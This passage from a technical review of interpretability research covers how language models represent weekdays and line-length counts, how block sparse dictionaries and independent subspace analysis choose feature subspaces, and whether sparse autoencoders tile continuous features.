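They then gave the model prompts that stop just before stating an hour, such as one about a train leaving on Wednesday, and moved the weekday's activation around the circle. Moving it halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A move of the same size outside the circle's plane, along the direction associated with early and late times, changed the prediction by −1.8 or +1.1 hours. So the model represents the time of day continuously, but it doesn't use the weekday circle for this.

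Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the arcs either. When a sentence divided an event between two days, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly stayed near the direction of one of the days and moved towards the centre of the ring. At an even split, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty. A single atom with a smaller coefficient describes this change better than a different angle.

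The same researchers also explain why steering can look smooth. When they moved around the ring at constant speed in layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. A late layer affects the output scores fairly directly, so intermediate activations there can produce intermediate probabilities even if the model never uses such values. Steering at layer 2 leaves 26 layers of computation that can turn gradual movement into steps.

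The steps might only reflect English having seven names for days. When Gupta and colleagues excluded all weekday words from the output, the sevenfold pattern weakened but didn't disappear. They interpret the flat regions as states that the model normally occupies, since earlier work found that models respond less to small changes around normal activations. They acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how reliable this sign is.

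Natural text shows more directly which values occur. In 49,678 excerpts ending in a weekday, the final word was replaced with each of the other six days in turn. Subtracting the average activation across the seven versions removed the effect of the preceding text. The remaining activations formed seven clusters, with a typical scatter of 0.23 times the ring's radius. If this scatter is equal in both directions within the plane, it corresponds to about 9° around the ring. Values spread evenly between the days would give about 15°, so the clusters are distinct but not especially tight.

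For weekday names in Llama, seven atoms in a plane fit the evidence better than a freely varying angle. The weekend and the seasons show that some arcs in Mistral contain meaningful values, but a few extra points don't form a continuous ring. A concept with only seven names is also a poor test of continuous features in general, and Gupta and colleagues leave concepts such as colour to future work.

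### Counting characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a quantity with many more values, the number of characters so far in a line of text. A language model needs this count to predict line breaks when the line width is fixed. The researchers investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of it, using prose they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

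The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisted curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. Ten latents responded to overlapping ranges of the count, usually with two active at a time, and together reconstructed the curve closely.

Character counts are whole numbers, so this feature also has a finite set of values, but the activations for neighbouring counts overlap heavily. Classifiers trained to read the count from activations after the first layers were typically off by five characters. The scatter is therefore about five times the spacing between values, compared with less than a fifth of the spacing for weekdays. One atom per count would have little meaning, because the activations for 42 and 43 characters are hardly distinguishable.

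To test whether the model uses the subspace, Gurnee and colleagues removed it from an early layer. Prediction became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also took a prompt whose last line contained 42 characters and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another, at the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six-dimensional part altered whether the model broke the line.

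These interventions show that the count in this subspace affects the output, but that would also be true if later layers used the ten latents separately. Gurnee and colleagues found more informative evidence in attention heads, which let a language model use information from earlier tokens. A head's attention to an earlier token depends on a matrix that combines that token's activation with the current token's. In some heads, this matrix rotates the curve of character counts relative to a similar curve for line widths. Each count then lines up with a slightly larger width, so the head attends strongly to the previous line break when the line is almost full.

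The same matrix works for every line width. If six dimensions are enough for the widths as well as the counts, the rotation needs only 36 numbers, while a separate score for each pair of 150 counts and 150 widths would need 22,500. A single direction wouldn't be enough, even though a linear readout predicts the count well (R² = 0.985). Multiplying one number for the count by one for the width gives a score that keeps growing as either increases, so it doesn't peak where they match. In this step, the network depends on the curve having more than one dimension and treats all the curve's values in the same way.

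### Local detectors in the same network

The count can still be described with atoms. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object, because the head's matrix also determines how strongly each latent for a count interacts with each latent for a width. They prefer the curve where they can find one because it replaces many interactions with a single rotation. They call the extra work of following the separate latents a "complexity tax".

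T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports latents in other models that respond most strongly at a particular position in the line and less on either side. Sparsity penalties favour such latents whenever an autoencoder has spare atoms, even if the network itself uses the whole curve, so finding them doesn't show which view matches the network's computation.

The later steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku provide better evidence for local detectors. Several heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and each responds most strongly at its own distance from the end of the line. Their combined output distinguishes distances that a single head would confuse, such as 5 and 17 remaining characters. At a later step, Gurnee and colleagues found latents that respond only when the predicted next word is too long for the remaining space. The network therefore seems to use the count as a position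 on a curve in one layer and divide the result into ranges in the next, so the better description can change between layers.

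## Are the size of the blocks and the partition into blocks determined?

Reconstruction error and the number of active blocks can't determine the size of the blocks or the partition, because merging blocks never has to worsen the fit and never raises the count. Block size has to be limited some other way, such as by a prior, a penalty on rank or a size fixed before training. Statistical independence can determine the partition in principle, since there is only one way to divide data into independent subspaces that can't be divided further. But that result assumes that the blocks together have no more coordinates than the data has dimensions, and dictionaries for neural networks usually have many times more.

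### Merging blocks never raises the count

A merged block can reproduce anything its parts can. It is active when at least one of them is, so it is never active more often than they are in total. If we keep merging, we end up with one block of size d that is always active and reproduces every activation exactly. Counting active blocks therefore tends to produce blocks that are too large, whereas counting coefficients tends to produce too many atoms.

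Suppose two independent features have one coordinate each, and each is on in 10% of samples. As separate blocks, they give an average of 0.20 active blocks per sample. A merged block is off only when both features are off, which happens in 81% of samples, so the average falls to 0.19. Minimizing the average number of active blocks would therefore merge the two features even though they are independent.

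Counting bits reverses this choice. If a block is on with probability p, signalling whether it is on takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which is 0.469 for p = 0.1. With 7 bits per coefficient, the separate features take 2 × 0.469 + 0.20 × 7 = 2.34 bits per sample, and the merged block takes H(0.19) + 0.19 × 14 = 3.36. Merging saves 0.24 bits of signalling but adds 1.26 bits of coefficients, because in 18% of samples only one feature is on and the sender spends 7 bits on a zero.

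The result changes if the features tend to occur together. In the table, each feature is still on in 10% of samples.

| Samples with both features on | Active blocks, apart | Active blocks, merged | Bits, apart | Bits, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never together) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.34 | 3.52 |
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 2.34 | 3.36 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2.34 | 2.71 |
| 10% (always together) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.34 | 1.87 |

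The two codes are equally long when both features are on in about 7.2% of samples. By this measure, we should merge the features only if each is on in at least 72% of the samples where the other is on.

That threshold depends on the code. Using 7 bits to code a zero is wasteful, and a better code for the merged block would assign zeros a high probability. Compared with coding the features separately, an ideal joint code saves their mutual information. If their values are otherwise unrelated, the saving is zero for independent features, 0.09 bits when both are on in 5% of samples, and 0.47 bits when they always occur together. With an ideal code, merging never adds bits, so the useful question is whether it saves any.

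The group lasso penalty, like the count, favours merging. If the two coordinates are a and b, the penalty is √(a² + b²) for the merged block, which is never more than the |a| + |b| for two separate atoms. A common correction multiplies each block's length by the square root of its size, but this overcorrects, because √2 · √(a² + b²) is never less than |a| + |b|. For points on a circle of radius 1, the corrected penalty is 1.41 for a block of two and averages 1.27 for two perpendicular atoms, so it favours the atoms.

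### A prior that charges for volume

The volume-based prior of Fel and colleagues, described earlier, gives a more balanced penalty. If a block is on with probability q and each entry of the activation has Gaussian noise with variance σ², each active block adds λ to half the squared error, where

λ = σ² ln(V(1 − q)/q)

and V is the volume of the ball of radius R that holds the block's coordinates. The formula compares two log-probabilities, ln(1 − q) for a block that is off and ln q − ln V for one that is on at a particular point. A larger ball spreads the probability more thinly, so any particular point in it costs more.

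For example, if length is in units of σ, R = 10 and q = 0.1, the penalty is 5.2 for a block with one coordinate, 7.9 for two and 37.6 for 16. A block is worth switching on only if it lowers the squared error by at least twice its penalty, which is 10.4 for one coordinate and 75 for 16. A one-dimensional feature spread evenly from −10 to 10 has an average squared length of 33, so a block with 16 coordinates would usually not be worth switching on for it.

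This penalty also gives the right result in the merging example, where the merged block needs a radius of 14.1 to hold both features at full strength. The average penalty per sample is 1.04 when the features are kept apart. Merging them raises it to 1.50 if they are independent and lowers it to 0.86 if they always occur together. The shape of the prior matters less than the volume. According to Fel and colleagues, replacing the ball with a Gaussian gives a similar penalty for switching a block on, plus a penalty on squared length.

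The prior explains why larger blocks should be penalized, but it does not set the block size in their trained dictionaries. Every block in a dictionary has the same size, which they choose before training. Two of their three designs keep a fixed number of active blocks, and the third uses a group lasso penalty with no term for size. To compare sizes, they had to train separate dictionaries and measure description length afterwards.

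The dimension of the space also limits how large the blocks can be. Fel and colleagues note that s active blocks of size k can all occupy separate directions in a d-dimensional space only if sk ≤ d. With 64 active blocks and 768 dimensions, k can be at most 12.

### A penalty on a block's rank

Dalili and Mahdavi let training reduce the dimension of each block. The encoder and decoder of a block together form a matrix W that maps an activation to the block's contribution. They add λ times the nuclear norm of each W to the average squared error. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. A block that reproduces k directions exactly has k singular values of 1 and a nuclear norm of k.

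The block therefore pays for each direction it can use, once for the whole dictionary and not every time it is active. Suppose a direction contributes an average of v to the squared length of the activations, and the block reproduces it scaled by a factor w. Its share of the loss is

v(1 − w)² + λw

which is lowest at w = 1 − λ/(2v), or at w = 0 if v is less than λ/2. Weak directions drop out completely. Because v is an average over all activations, a rare feature can lose its dimensions even if it is strong when present.

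Under idealised conditions, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this penalty puts a whole feature into one block. Their theorem assumes that:

- the data contain a single feature, spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t in a k-dimensional subspace;
- each block has at least k coordinates, and only one block is active at a time;
- λ is positive and less than t²/k.

Every dictionary with the lowest loss then uses the same block for almost every point. The block's matrix is (1 − λk/(2t²))P, where P projects onto the feature's subspace. Training to the optimum would therefore recover both the subspace and its dimension, even if the block had spare coordinates. The reconstruction is too short, but the condition on λ keeps it above half the correct length.

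The proof shows why dividing the sphere among several blocks is less efficient than using one. Any region of the sphere with positive probability contains points that vary in all k directions, so every block in use needs k directions of its own. Each direction also carries less variance, because the block receives only some of the points.

For a circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1, a single block has an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18. If we use two blocks instead, one for the points within 45° of the horizontal axis and one for the rest, the best matrices give a total error of 0.07 and a penalty of 0.27, so the loss rises from 0.19 to 0.33. With the ℓ1 penalty, by contrast, an extra atom in the plane lowered the loss.

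The theorem rules out splitting but doesn't address merging, because it covers only one feature. The nuclear norm doesn't prevent merging either. If two features lie in perpendicular subspaces, a merged block has the same singular values as the two separate blocks together, so the penalty is the same. If the features also never occur together, the error is the same, so both partitions have the same loss. If they sometimes occur together and only one block can be active at a time, the merged block has the lower loss, provided it is wide enough.

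A six-coordinate block in their GPT-2 dictionary may be an example. It responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy distinct regions within it. This could be one feature for time or several features merged in training, and the objective does not favor either reading.

### Tests with known dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on synthetic activations, each the sum of eight features drawn from a set of 128. Each feature had between one and eight dimensions. The dictionary had 128 blocks with 10 coordinates each, and eight blocks were active at a time. They defined a block's effective rank as the number of singular values of W needed to account for 90% of the sum of their squares.

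Without the penalty, the effective rank was 7.1 for blocks matched to one-dimensional features and 8.1 for those matched to eight-dimensional features, so it barely reflected the true dimension. With the penalty, the ranks were 4.2 and 7.9, and the share of variance explained fell slightly, from 98.3% to 97.2%. The penalty mostly removed unused dimensions from the blocks matched to one-dimensional features, but those blocks still kept about four dimensions each.

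In another test, without the penalty, they tried blocks that were too small for some features, using the same sums of four features, each with up to 16 dimensions, on which they had counted atoms. Blocks of 16 dimensions kept almost every feature whole, and the largest features used 1.2 blocks on average. Blocks of eight kept eight-dimensional features whole but split 12- and 16-dimensional ones between about two blocks. The smaller blocks explained 83–84% of the variance within those larger features, compared with 96–98% for blocks of 16. Only four blocks could be active in either case, so four large features needed more blocks of eight than the limit allowed.

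These tests support choosing blocks that are somewhat too large over ones that are too small. But in the first test, and with the blocks of 16 in the second, the dictionary had exactly as many blocks as there were features. Every feature could have its own block, so there was little pressure to combine several features in one block. In a real network, nobody knows the number of features.

### How many dimensions do the blocks in DINOv3 fill?

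Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries on DINOv3 and measured how many of each block's dimensions the data effectively use. Their measure was the stable rank, the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along the axis where they vary most. It is 1 if the coordinates vary along a single line and equals the block size if they vary equally in every direction. As they increased the block size to 16, the average stable rank levelled off between two and four. They conclude that DINOv3's features are on average roughly three-dimensional, and suggest that this may reflect the spatial nature of vision tasks.

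Fel and colleagues also computed an effective rank for the same blocks, which they define as the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares. This measure gives more weight to the weaker axes, and the results are very different. For blocks of 16, the effective rank was about 10 in two of their designs and 2.7 in the group lasso design.

The stable rank and the effective rank can differ without contradicting each other. Suppose the strongest of 16 axes has a third of the variance and the other 15 share the rest equally. The stable rank is then 3 and the effective rank is 11.5. Reducing this block to three dimensions would keep only 42% of the variance. A stable rank of three therefore shows that the strongest axis has about a third of the variance, but not that three dimensions are enough to describe the block.

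Fel and colleagues captured the curve in InceptionV1 with a single block of 16 and measured how much of the variance belongs to each harmonic of the orientation angle. The first four harmonics account for 58.9%, 18.3%, 12.0% and 7.2%. If each harmonic traces a circle in its own perpendicular plane, these four alone span eight dimensions and the stable rank is 3.4, but the feature's intrinsic dimension is 1. An average stable rank of three could therefore come from features with equal variance in three dimensions or from curves that span many more.

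### Is this a property of the network or of the method?

The effective ranks depend heavily on the method. All three designs described the same activations with blocks of the same size, but the effective rank was below three in one design and about 10 in the others. Fel and colleagues attribute the low figure to the group lasso penalty, which concentrates each block on a few directions. In the other two designs, which have no such penalty, spare coordinates can lower the reconstruction error by fitting noise or parts of other features, so a block may have a high effective rank even if its main feature needs fewer dimensions.

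The synthetic test of Dalili and Mahdavi supports the same conclusion, since blocks for one-dimensional features had an effective rank of 7.1 without a penalty. But this is the effective rank of the block's matrix, and the data passing through it could still vary mostly along one axis.

The stable rank seems to depend less on the method, since its average levels off in the same range across the three designs. But all three use a linear encoder and decoder and select blocks by length alone, so any tendency of this procedure to give a block one dominant axis would appear in all of them. Training blocks on random vectors with the same covariance as DINOv3's activations would show how large this effect is.

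Fel and colleagues ran a control of this kind for the curve in InceptionV1. They passed an artificial signal containing only the first harmonic and random noise through the trained block. In the output, the second and third harmonics each accounted for about 0.04% of the variance, compared with 18.3% and 12.0% for the real signal. The extra harmonics therefore come from the network. For DINOv3, there is good evidence that a few directions dominate a typical block, but weaker evidence that a typical feature has three dimensions.

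### Independence as a criterion for the partition

Statistical independence, a criterion from older work in signal processing, doesn't involve choosing a block size. Independent component analysis estimates A and y from data x = Ay, assuming that A is an invertible matrix and the entries of y are statistically independent. As *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains, this works only if at most one entry of y is Gaussian, because rotating independent Gaussians of equal variance gives new Gaussians that are also independent.

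Independent subspace analysis replaces the single entries with groups that are independent of each other, though coordinates within a group may depend on each other. According to *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, if the data have been rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, we can at best find the subspaces up to their order and a rotation inside each. This is the same freedom that a block has.

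Early versions of independent subspace analysis required groups of equal size. Theis (2006) removed this requirement in *Towards a General Independent Subspace Analysis* by looking for irreducible subspaces, which can't be divided into smaller independent parts. *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that the division into irreducible subspaces is unique, with no restriction on their sizes. So if the assumptions hold, the data determine both the size of the blocks and the partition.

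Two independent circles together span four dimensions. We can't divide either circle further, because its two coordinates depend on each other. If we pair one axis from each circle, the two pairs are no longer independent. The only valid partition is therefore the two original planes. It is the finest partition that we can code block by block without increasing the description length.

Sparsity helps determine the size of a block. Suppose a block has two coordinates that are independent Gaussians of equal variance when the block is on and zero when it is off. Among active samples, we could split the plane into independent coordinates along any two perpendicular axes. Across all samples, however, the coordinates are dependent, because a nonzero value of one means the other is nonzero too. If the block is on 10% of the time, their mutual information is 0.47 bits whichever perpendicular axes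 we choose. The plane is therefore irreducible when we include the inactive samples, and the ambiguity between Gaussian axes is no longer a reason to split it.

*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the idea to data that are a nonlinear function of the hidden coordinates, where some coordinates may be one-dimensional and others grouped. Under its conditions, the groups are still identifiable, but only up to an invertible map within each group. We would then know which coordinates belong together, but not whether they form a circle or an ellipse.

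### Features are rarely exactly independent

If blocks must be strictly independent, even weakly dependent features belong in the same block. The two features that are each on in 10% of samples and both on in 5% have only 0.09 bits of mutual information, but they still form one irreducible subspace. In language, features that reflect the same topic or style tend to occur together. If chains of weak dependence connect most features, the strict criterion might put all of a layer's features in one block. In practice, we have to decide how much dependence to ignore, and the partition can change with that threshold.

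In *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'*, Szabó and Lőrincz (2007) first look for one-dimensional components and then group those that still depend on each other. Their method doesn't require the dimensions of the subspaces in advance.

The first step could find directions that mix different subspaces, so the method needs a guarantee. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* gives a sufficient condition for subspaces of any dimensions. If u₁, …, u_k are the coordinates in one group, every unit vector w must satisfy

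H(w₁u₁ + … + w_k u_k) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_k²H(u_k)

where H is now the entropy of a continuous variable. A uniform circle satisfies this with equality, because its projection has the same entropy in every direction and the squares of w add up to 1. The same is true of any distribution that looks the same in all directions.

### More coordinates than dimensions

A larger obstacle is that these methods need to invert the mixture. The model in *Independent Process Analysis* requires the columns of A to be linearly independent, so the blocks together can have at most d coordinates. The main GPT-2 dictionary of Dalili and Mahdavi has 24,576 coordinates in 768 dimensions, so the uniqueness result doesn't apply to it.

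Sparsity could make up for the missing dimensions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) studies when two training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from their order and signs. One of its conditions is that no two atoms always occur together, which atoms in a block break by definition. A block's basis is unique only up to rotation, so the directions of its atoms can't be identified, but the subspace they span may be. A definition of identifiability for blocks would have to allow a rotation inside each block as well as changes of order and sign.

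Another way to find subspaces is to group the samples. Sparse subspace clustering writes each point as a combination of a few other points, links it to them and treats each connected group as a subspace. Fel and colleagues point out that this method fails when activations are sums of several features. The older coding method of Ma and colleagues has the same limitation. Even without such sums, sparse subspace clustering can split one subspace into several. If the points in a four-dimensional subspace lie close to two perpendicular planes, each point may be written using only points near its own plane, and the method then reports two subspaces.

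Knowing the right partition still wouldn't guarantee that we could find the active blocks. If μ is the largest overlap between any two blocks, a version of orthogonal matching pursuit that selects whole blocks is certain to find s active ones, without noise, when

s < ½(1 + 1/μ)

Dalili and Mahdavi cite this condition and measure the overlap between blocks in a smaller GPT-2 dictionary, with 10 active blocks of six coordinates. Among the 500 most active blocks, the median overlap between two blocks was 0.131, and only 0.16% of pairs overlapped by more than 0.5. Random five-dimensional subspaces would overlap by about 0.13, so most of these blocks are no more alike than random subspaces, which is evidence against many blocks covering the same subspace. But with 10 active blocks, the condition requires every overlap to be below 0.053. Even if no pair overlapped by more than the median, the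 guarantee would cover at most four active blocks.

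## Do trained sparse autoencoders tile subspaces?

Trained autoencoders often tile, but more coarsely and less neatly than one would expect from the sparsity penalties alone. In synthetic tests, they tile a feature when the dictionary has spare atoms and the feature's length varies little. In language models, latents respond to limited parts of a continuous feature, and they outnumber the subspace's dimensions. But many of these latents overlap or also respond to other properties, and researchers haven't found the dense sets of nearly parallel atoms that unlimited tiling would produce.

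### A single feature with latents to spare

Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on one synthetic feature at a time, with a loss equal to the squared error plus 0.1 times the ℓ1 penalty. On a circle of radius 1, the loss kept falling as they added latents and levelled off only after several dozen.

Tiling a plane can lower the loss by at most 20% compared with a signed basis, which has two opposite latents for each axis, one for positive values and one for negative values. In a plane, the signed basis uses four latents and gives a loss of 0.122 with the best coefficients. Infinitely many atoms would give 0.0975.

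Subspaces with more dimensions have room for more tiles. On spheres of radius 1, the loss in the higher dimensions was still falling at 10,000 latents. In six to eight dimensions, it fell roughly as the number of latents to the power −0.05 from 100 to 10,000 latents, so a hundredfold increase in latents lowered the loss by about 20%.

When the feature's length also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped falling at about 2k latents for a k-dimensional feature. This is the size of a signed basis, which is probably what the autoencoders learned. The same thing happened with a different sparsity penalty and JumpReLU autoencoders, which keep a coefficient only if it exceeds a learned threshold.

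### Why a varying length can stop the tiling

The ℓ1 penalty itself doesn't explain this plateau. A ring of eight atoms has a 17% lower penalty than a signed basis at every length, so with the best possible codes the penalty would still favour tiling.

A more likely explanation is the encoder. A ReLU latent fires when the activation's projection onto the encoder's direction exceeds a fixed threshold, and the projection grows with the activation's length. In a ring of eight, each latent should fire only within 45° of its atom. A threshold set for length 0.5 lets the latent fire within 80° at length 2, where an average of 3.6 latents fire for each point instead of two. A threshold set for length 2 stops the latent from firing for any vector shorter than 1.41. A signed basis avoids this problem because its latents can use a threshold of zero, which lets them fire within 90° at every length.

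If this explanation is right, the plateau might not occur in TopK autoencoders. Lengthening a vector scales all its projections equally, so without offsets TopK selects the same latents at every length. Bhalla and colleagues found a difference of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B, where TopK latents divided the space around the weekday circle by angle and ℓ1 latents with straight boundaries.

TopK autoencoders can tile. Dalili and Mahdavi trained them on a circle, a sphere and a helix in 64 dimensions, with 256 atoms and four latents active at a time. Two or three coefficients are enough to reproduce these shapes exactly, but the latents still specialised in separate regions. Tiling therefore does not require a shortage of active latents.

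Michaud and colleagues think varying length is the more realistic case and that the early plateau is probably the strongest argument against runaway tiling. But their lengths varied by a factor of four, and some real features vary less. On the weekday circle in Llama, an even split between two days moved the activation only about a quarter of the way to the centre. If lengths range from 0.75 to 1, a latent that fires within 45° of its direction at the shorter length fires within 58° at the longer one. A coarse ring of latents could still work with that much variation, but a very fine one could not.

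### How a dictionary divides its latents among features

In a real autoencoder, features compete for latents. Michaud and colleagues model this competition by assuming that each latent serves one feature, that its atom lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces are perpendicular. If feature i is present with probability p_i and has n_i latents, the total loss is then

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

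where L_i(n_i) is the average loss on feature i when it is present. The best dictionary minimises this sum for a fixed total number of latents, M.

Once an on/off feature has one latent, a second adds nothing. The best dictionary of M latents therefore gives one latent to each of the M most common features, so a wider dictionary always finds more features.

A continuous feature may keep benefiting from extra latents. Suppose its loss falls as n_i^(−β), and feature frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)) when we sort features from the most common to the rarest. One more latent on feature i lowers the total loss by about

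β p_i n_i^(−(1+β))

In the best allocation, this gain is the same for every feature that has latents. Otherwise, we could lower the loss by moving a latent from one feature to another. Solving for n_i gives

n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

The outcome depends on whether β is larger than α. If it is, the exponent of i is above −1, and the sum of these terms grows without limit as we include more features. Each feature's share of the latents then shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, and the number of features found grows in proportion to M.

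If β is smaller than α, the sum approaches a finite limit, so the most common features keep a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary is. The number of features found grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the most common feature gets about a third of all latents, the ten most common get 71%, and making the dictionary ten times as wide increases the number of features found only fivefold.

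A single continuous feature can cause this. In the simulation with 100 million latents and 3 million discovered features, only the most common feature had a loss that fell as a power law. All the others were on/off features, with α = 0.5. The gain formula gives almost the same split for β = 0.05. With 97 million latents assigned to the most common feature and 3 million to the others, the gain from adding one more to either group is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

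Those 97 million latents reduce the common feature's loss by only 60%. They are worthwhile in the model because the feature occurs so often and the power law never ends. With an ℓ1 penalty, the power law has to end, because even a perfect tiling must use coefficients that add up to the feature's length. For the six-dimensional sphere, the loss can fall from about 0.19 with a signed basis to 0.0975 at best. If the measured slope continued, the loss would reach that limit at around 7 million latents, so the simulation probably exaggerates how many latents one sphere could use.

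### Which case describes real autoencoders?

Michaud and colleagues leave this open because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of their loss curves. They looked for clues to α in Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents of two autoencoders by how often they fire and fitted a power law to ranks 100 through 10,000. The slopes were −0.74 for the autoencoder with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with 32,000.

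They read these slopes as α between about 0.5 and 0.7. That is above the β of 0.05 from the spheres, so it would imply runaway tiling. But the model's frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)), so a slope of −0.74 gives α = −0.26. If each latent matched one feature, the measurements would therefore support the case in which wider dictionaries keep finding new features.

However, latents might not match features one to one, and tiling would flatten the curve by dividing a common feature's occurrences among many latents. If every feature were tiled as in the model, each latent of feature i would fire in proportion to p_i/n_i, which is proportional to p_i^(β/(1+β)). With β = 0.05, features that differ a thousandfold in frequency would have latents that differ by only 40%, and the curve would be almost flat. The measured frequencies fall about 30-fold between the 100th and the 10,000th latent in the smaller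 dictionary, and 14-fold in the larger one. This is evidence against all features being tiled with β = 0.05, but not against heavy tiling of a few features.

A finely tiled subspace should contain many nearly parallel atoms. In Gemma Scope autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, atoms were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but few were almost parallel. Some of the autoencoders had 10 to 100 latents whose atoms had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined one autoencoder and found that all of these neighbours were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of over 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did fire in these pairs responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the autoencoder had started to tile a continuous feature and the sparsity penalty then switched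 off one latent in each pair.

This test can detect only fine tilings, because neighbours in an evenly spaced ring have a similarity above 0.97 only if the ring has at least 26 atoms. In a ring of eight, the similarity is 0.71. In InceptionV1, a substantial fraction of latents did have very similar neighbours, but these neighbours might be duplicates, which the ℓ1 penalty does little to prevent.

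Dalili and Mahdavi grouped the atoms of published autoencoders by similarity and counted the dimensions needed to account for 80% of the variance in each group. The median group had 2.18 atoms per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. This suggests that some redundancy is common, but these ratios are far below those of a fine tiling of a plane, which would have dozens of atoms for two dimensions. Grouping by similarity could also separate atoms on opposite sides of the same feature, so the ratios don't measure the total number of atoms that represent each feature.

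### Scaling across layers

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) measures reconstruction error for 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and estimates how quickly the error at each layer falls as the dictionary gets wider. About five sixths of the way through the models, with 50 latents active, the error falls roughly as width to the power −0.15, so doubling the width lowers it by about 10%.

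The rate varies with the geometry of a layer's activations, including their curvature, which is how quickly they depart from a flat approximation around each point. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation in the rate between layers, and intrinsic dimension alone for 81%. The two measures are correlated, and both change with depth. But when Zaher and colleagues held out blocks of neighbouring layers, the two measures together predicted the rate better than depth alone.

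To separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature, they trained TopK autoencoders on 150 synthetic manifolds in 128 dimensions, with 256 to 4,096 latents, of which 32 were active. For manifolds with at least seven intrinsic dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell, compared with 9% for curvature. Curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest width. The autoencoders reconstructed exactly flat manifolds almost perfectly, as expected when there are more active latents than subspace dimensions. A curved manifold can span more dimensions than there are active latents, so different regions may need different groups of latents.

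These results make it plausible that continuous features influence how autoencoders scale, but they don't establish whether latents accumulate on common features. In the allocation model, the total loss falls as M^(−min(α, β)), so a measured exponent of 0.15 could be either α or β. By the covering argument, the squared error of a tiling with one active atom falls as N^(−2/(k−1)), so tiling a feature of about 14 dimensions would produce an exponent of 0.15. Finding ever rarer on/off features could produce the same exponent.

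The exponent also can't be compared directly with the 0.05 from the spheres, because the loss for the spheres included the sparsity penalty. The evidence is further limited because most layers had autoencoders of only two widths, and the amount of training varied with width.

### What changes as more latents are active

To see what happens to each feature as the number of active latents changes, Bhalla and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with known features. They used 48 shapes: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each shape in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space and scaled all the shapes to the same average squared length. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes, with almost no noise. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on this data, varying the number of latents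 active at a time from 3 to 25 across autoencoders.

To test for capture, they chose a few atoms whose directions best explained a shape and reconstructed the shape using only those atoms' trained coefficients. They also counted the latents that fired on at least 10% of the shape's points and measured how widely each latent's points were spread.

Bhalla and colleagues describe three stages as more latents become active. In shattering, when very few latents were active, unrelated groups of atoms represented different parts of a shape, and shapes shared atoms. In capture, with an intermediate number active, a compact set of atoms spanned each shape's subspace. In dilution, with many active, redundant atoms fired on each point and responded less specifically.

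The best number of active latents depends on the measure. Reconstruction from a few atoms was best with about four active latents. The pattern of which latents are active together separated the shapes most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active.

Counting coordinates favours the second range. The shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so a sum of four needs about 10.5 coefficients to be coded exactly. With four active latents, each shape gets one on average, which can't reproduce a circle or a sphere exactly. The peak at four therefore shows where a small group does best relative to other settings, but actually capturing most shapes takes more active latents.

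The same count helps explain both ends of the progression. With three active latents, four shapes can't each have their own, so some of the sharing between shapes comes from having too few coefficients. This sharing differs from tiling, where separate atoms cover separate parts of one feature. With 25 active latents, a TopK autoencoder has more than twice as many coefficients as it needs but still keeps the 25 largest, so some redundancy is almost unavoidable. Real activations contain an unknown and varying number of features, so a fixed number of active latents could be too small for some activations and too large for others.

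### Large features fail first

In the earlier synthetic test of Dalili and Mahdavi, where each data point is the sum of four out of 256 features, halving the number of active latents to 32 raised the average number of atoms per 16-dimensional feature from 31.8 to 646.8. The counts for smaller features fell only slightly, from 17.9 to 15.0 for eight dimensions and from 25.9 to 22.7 for 12, and stayed close to the two atoms per dimension that a signed basis uses. The autoencoder explained about as much of the smaller features' variance as before.

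If feature dimensions are evenly spread from 1 to 16, an exact code for four features needs about 34 coefficients on average, so 32 is only slightly too few. One coefficient can account for about a quarter of a four-dimensional feature but only a sixteenth of a 16-dimensional one. Since all features have the same average squared length, reconstructing the lower-dimensional ones first reduces the error most when coefficients are scarce, and the highest-dimensional features are reconstructed least well.

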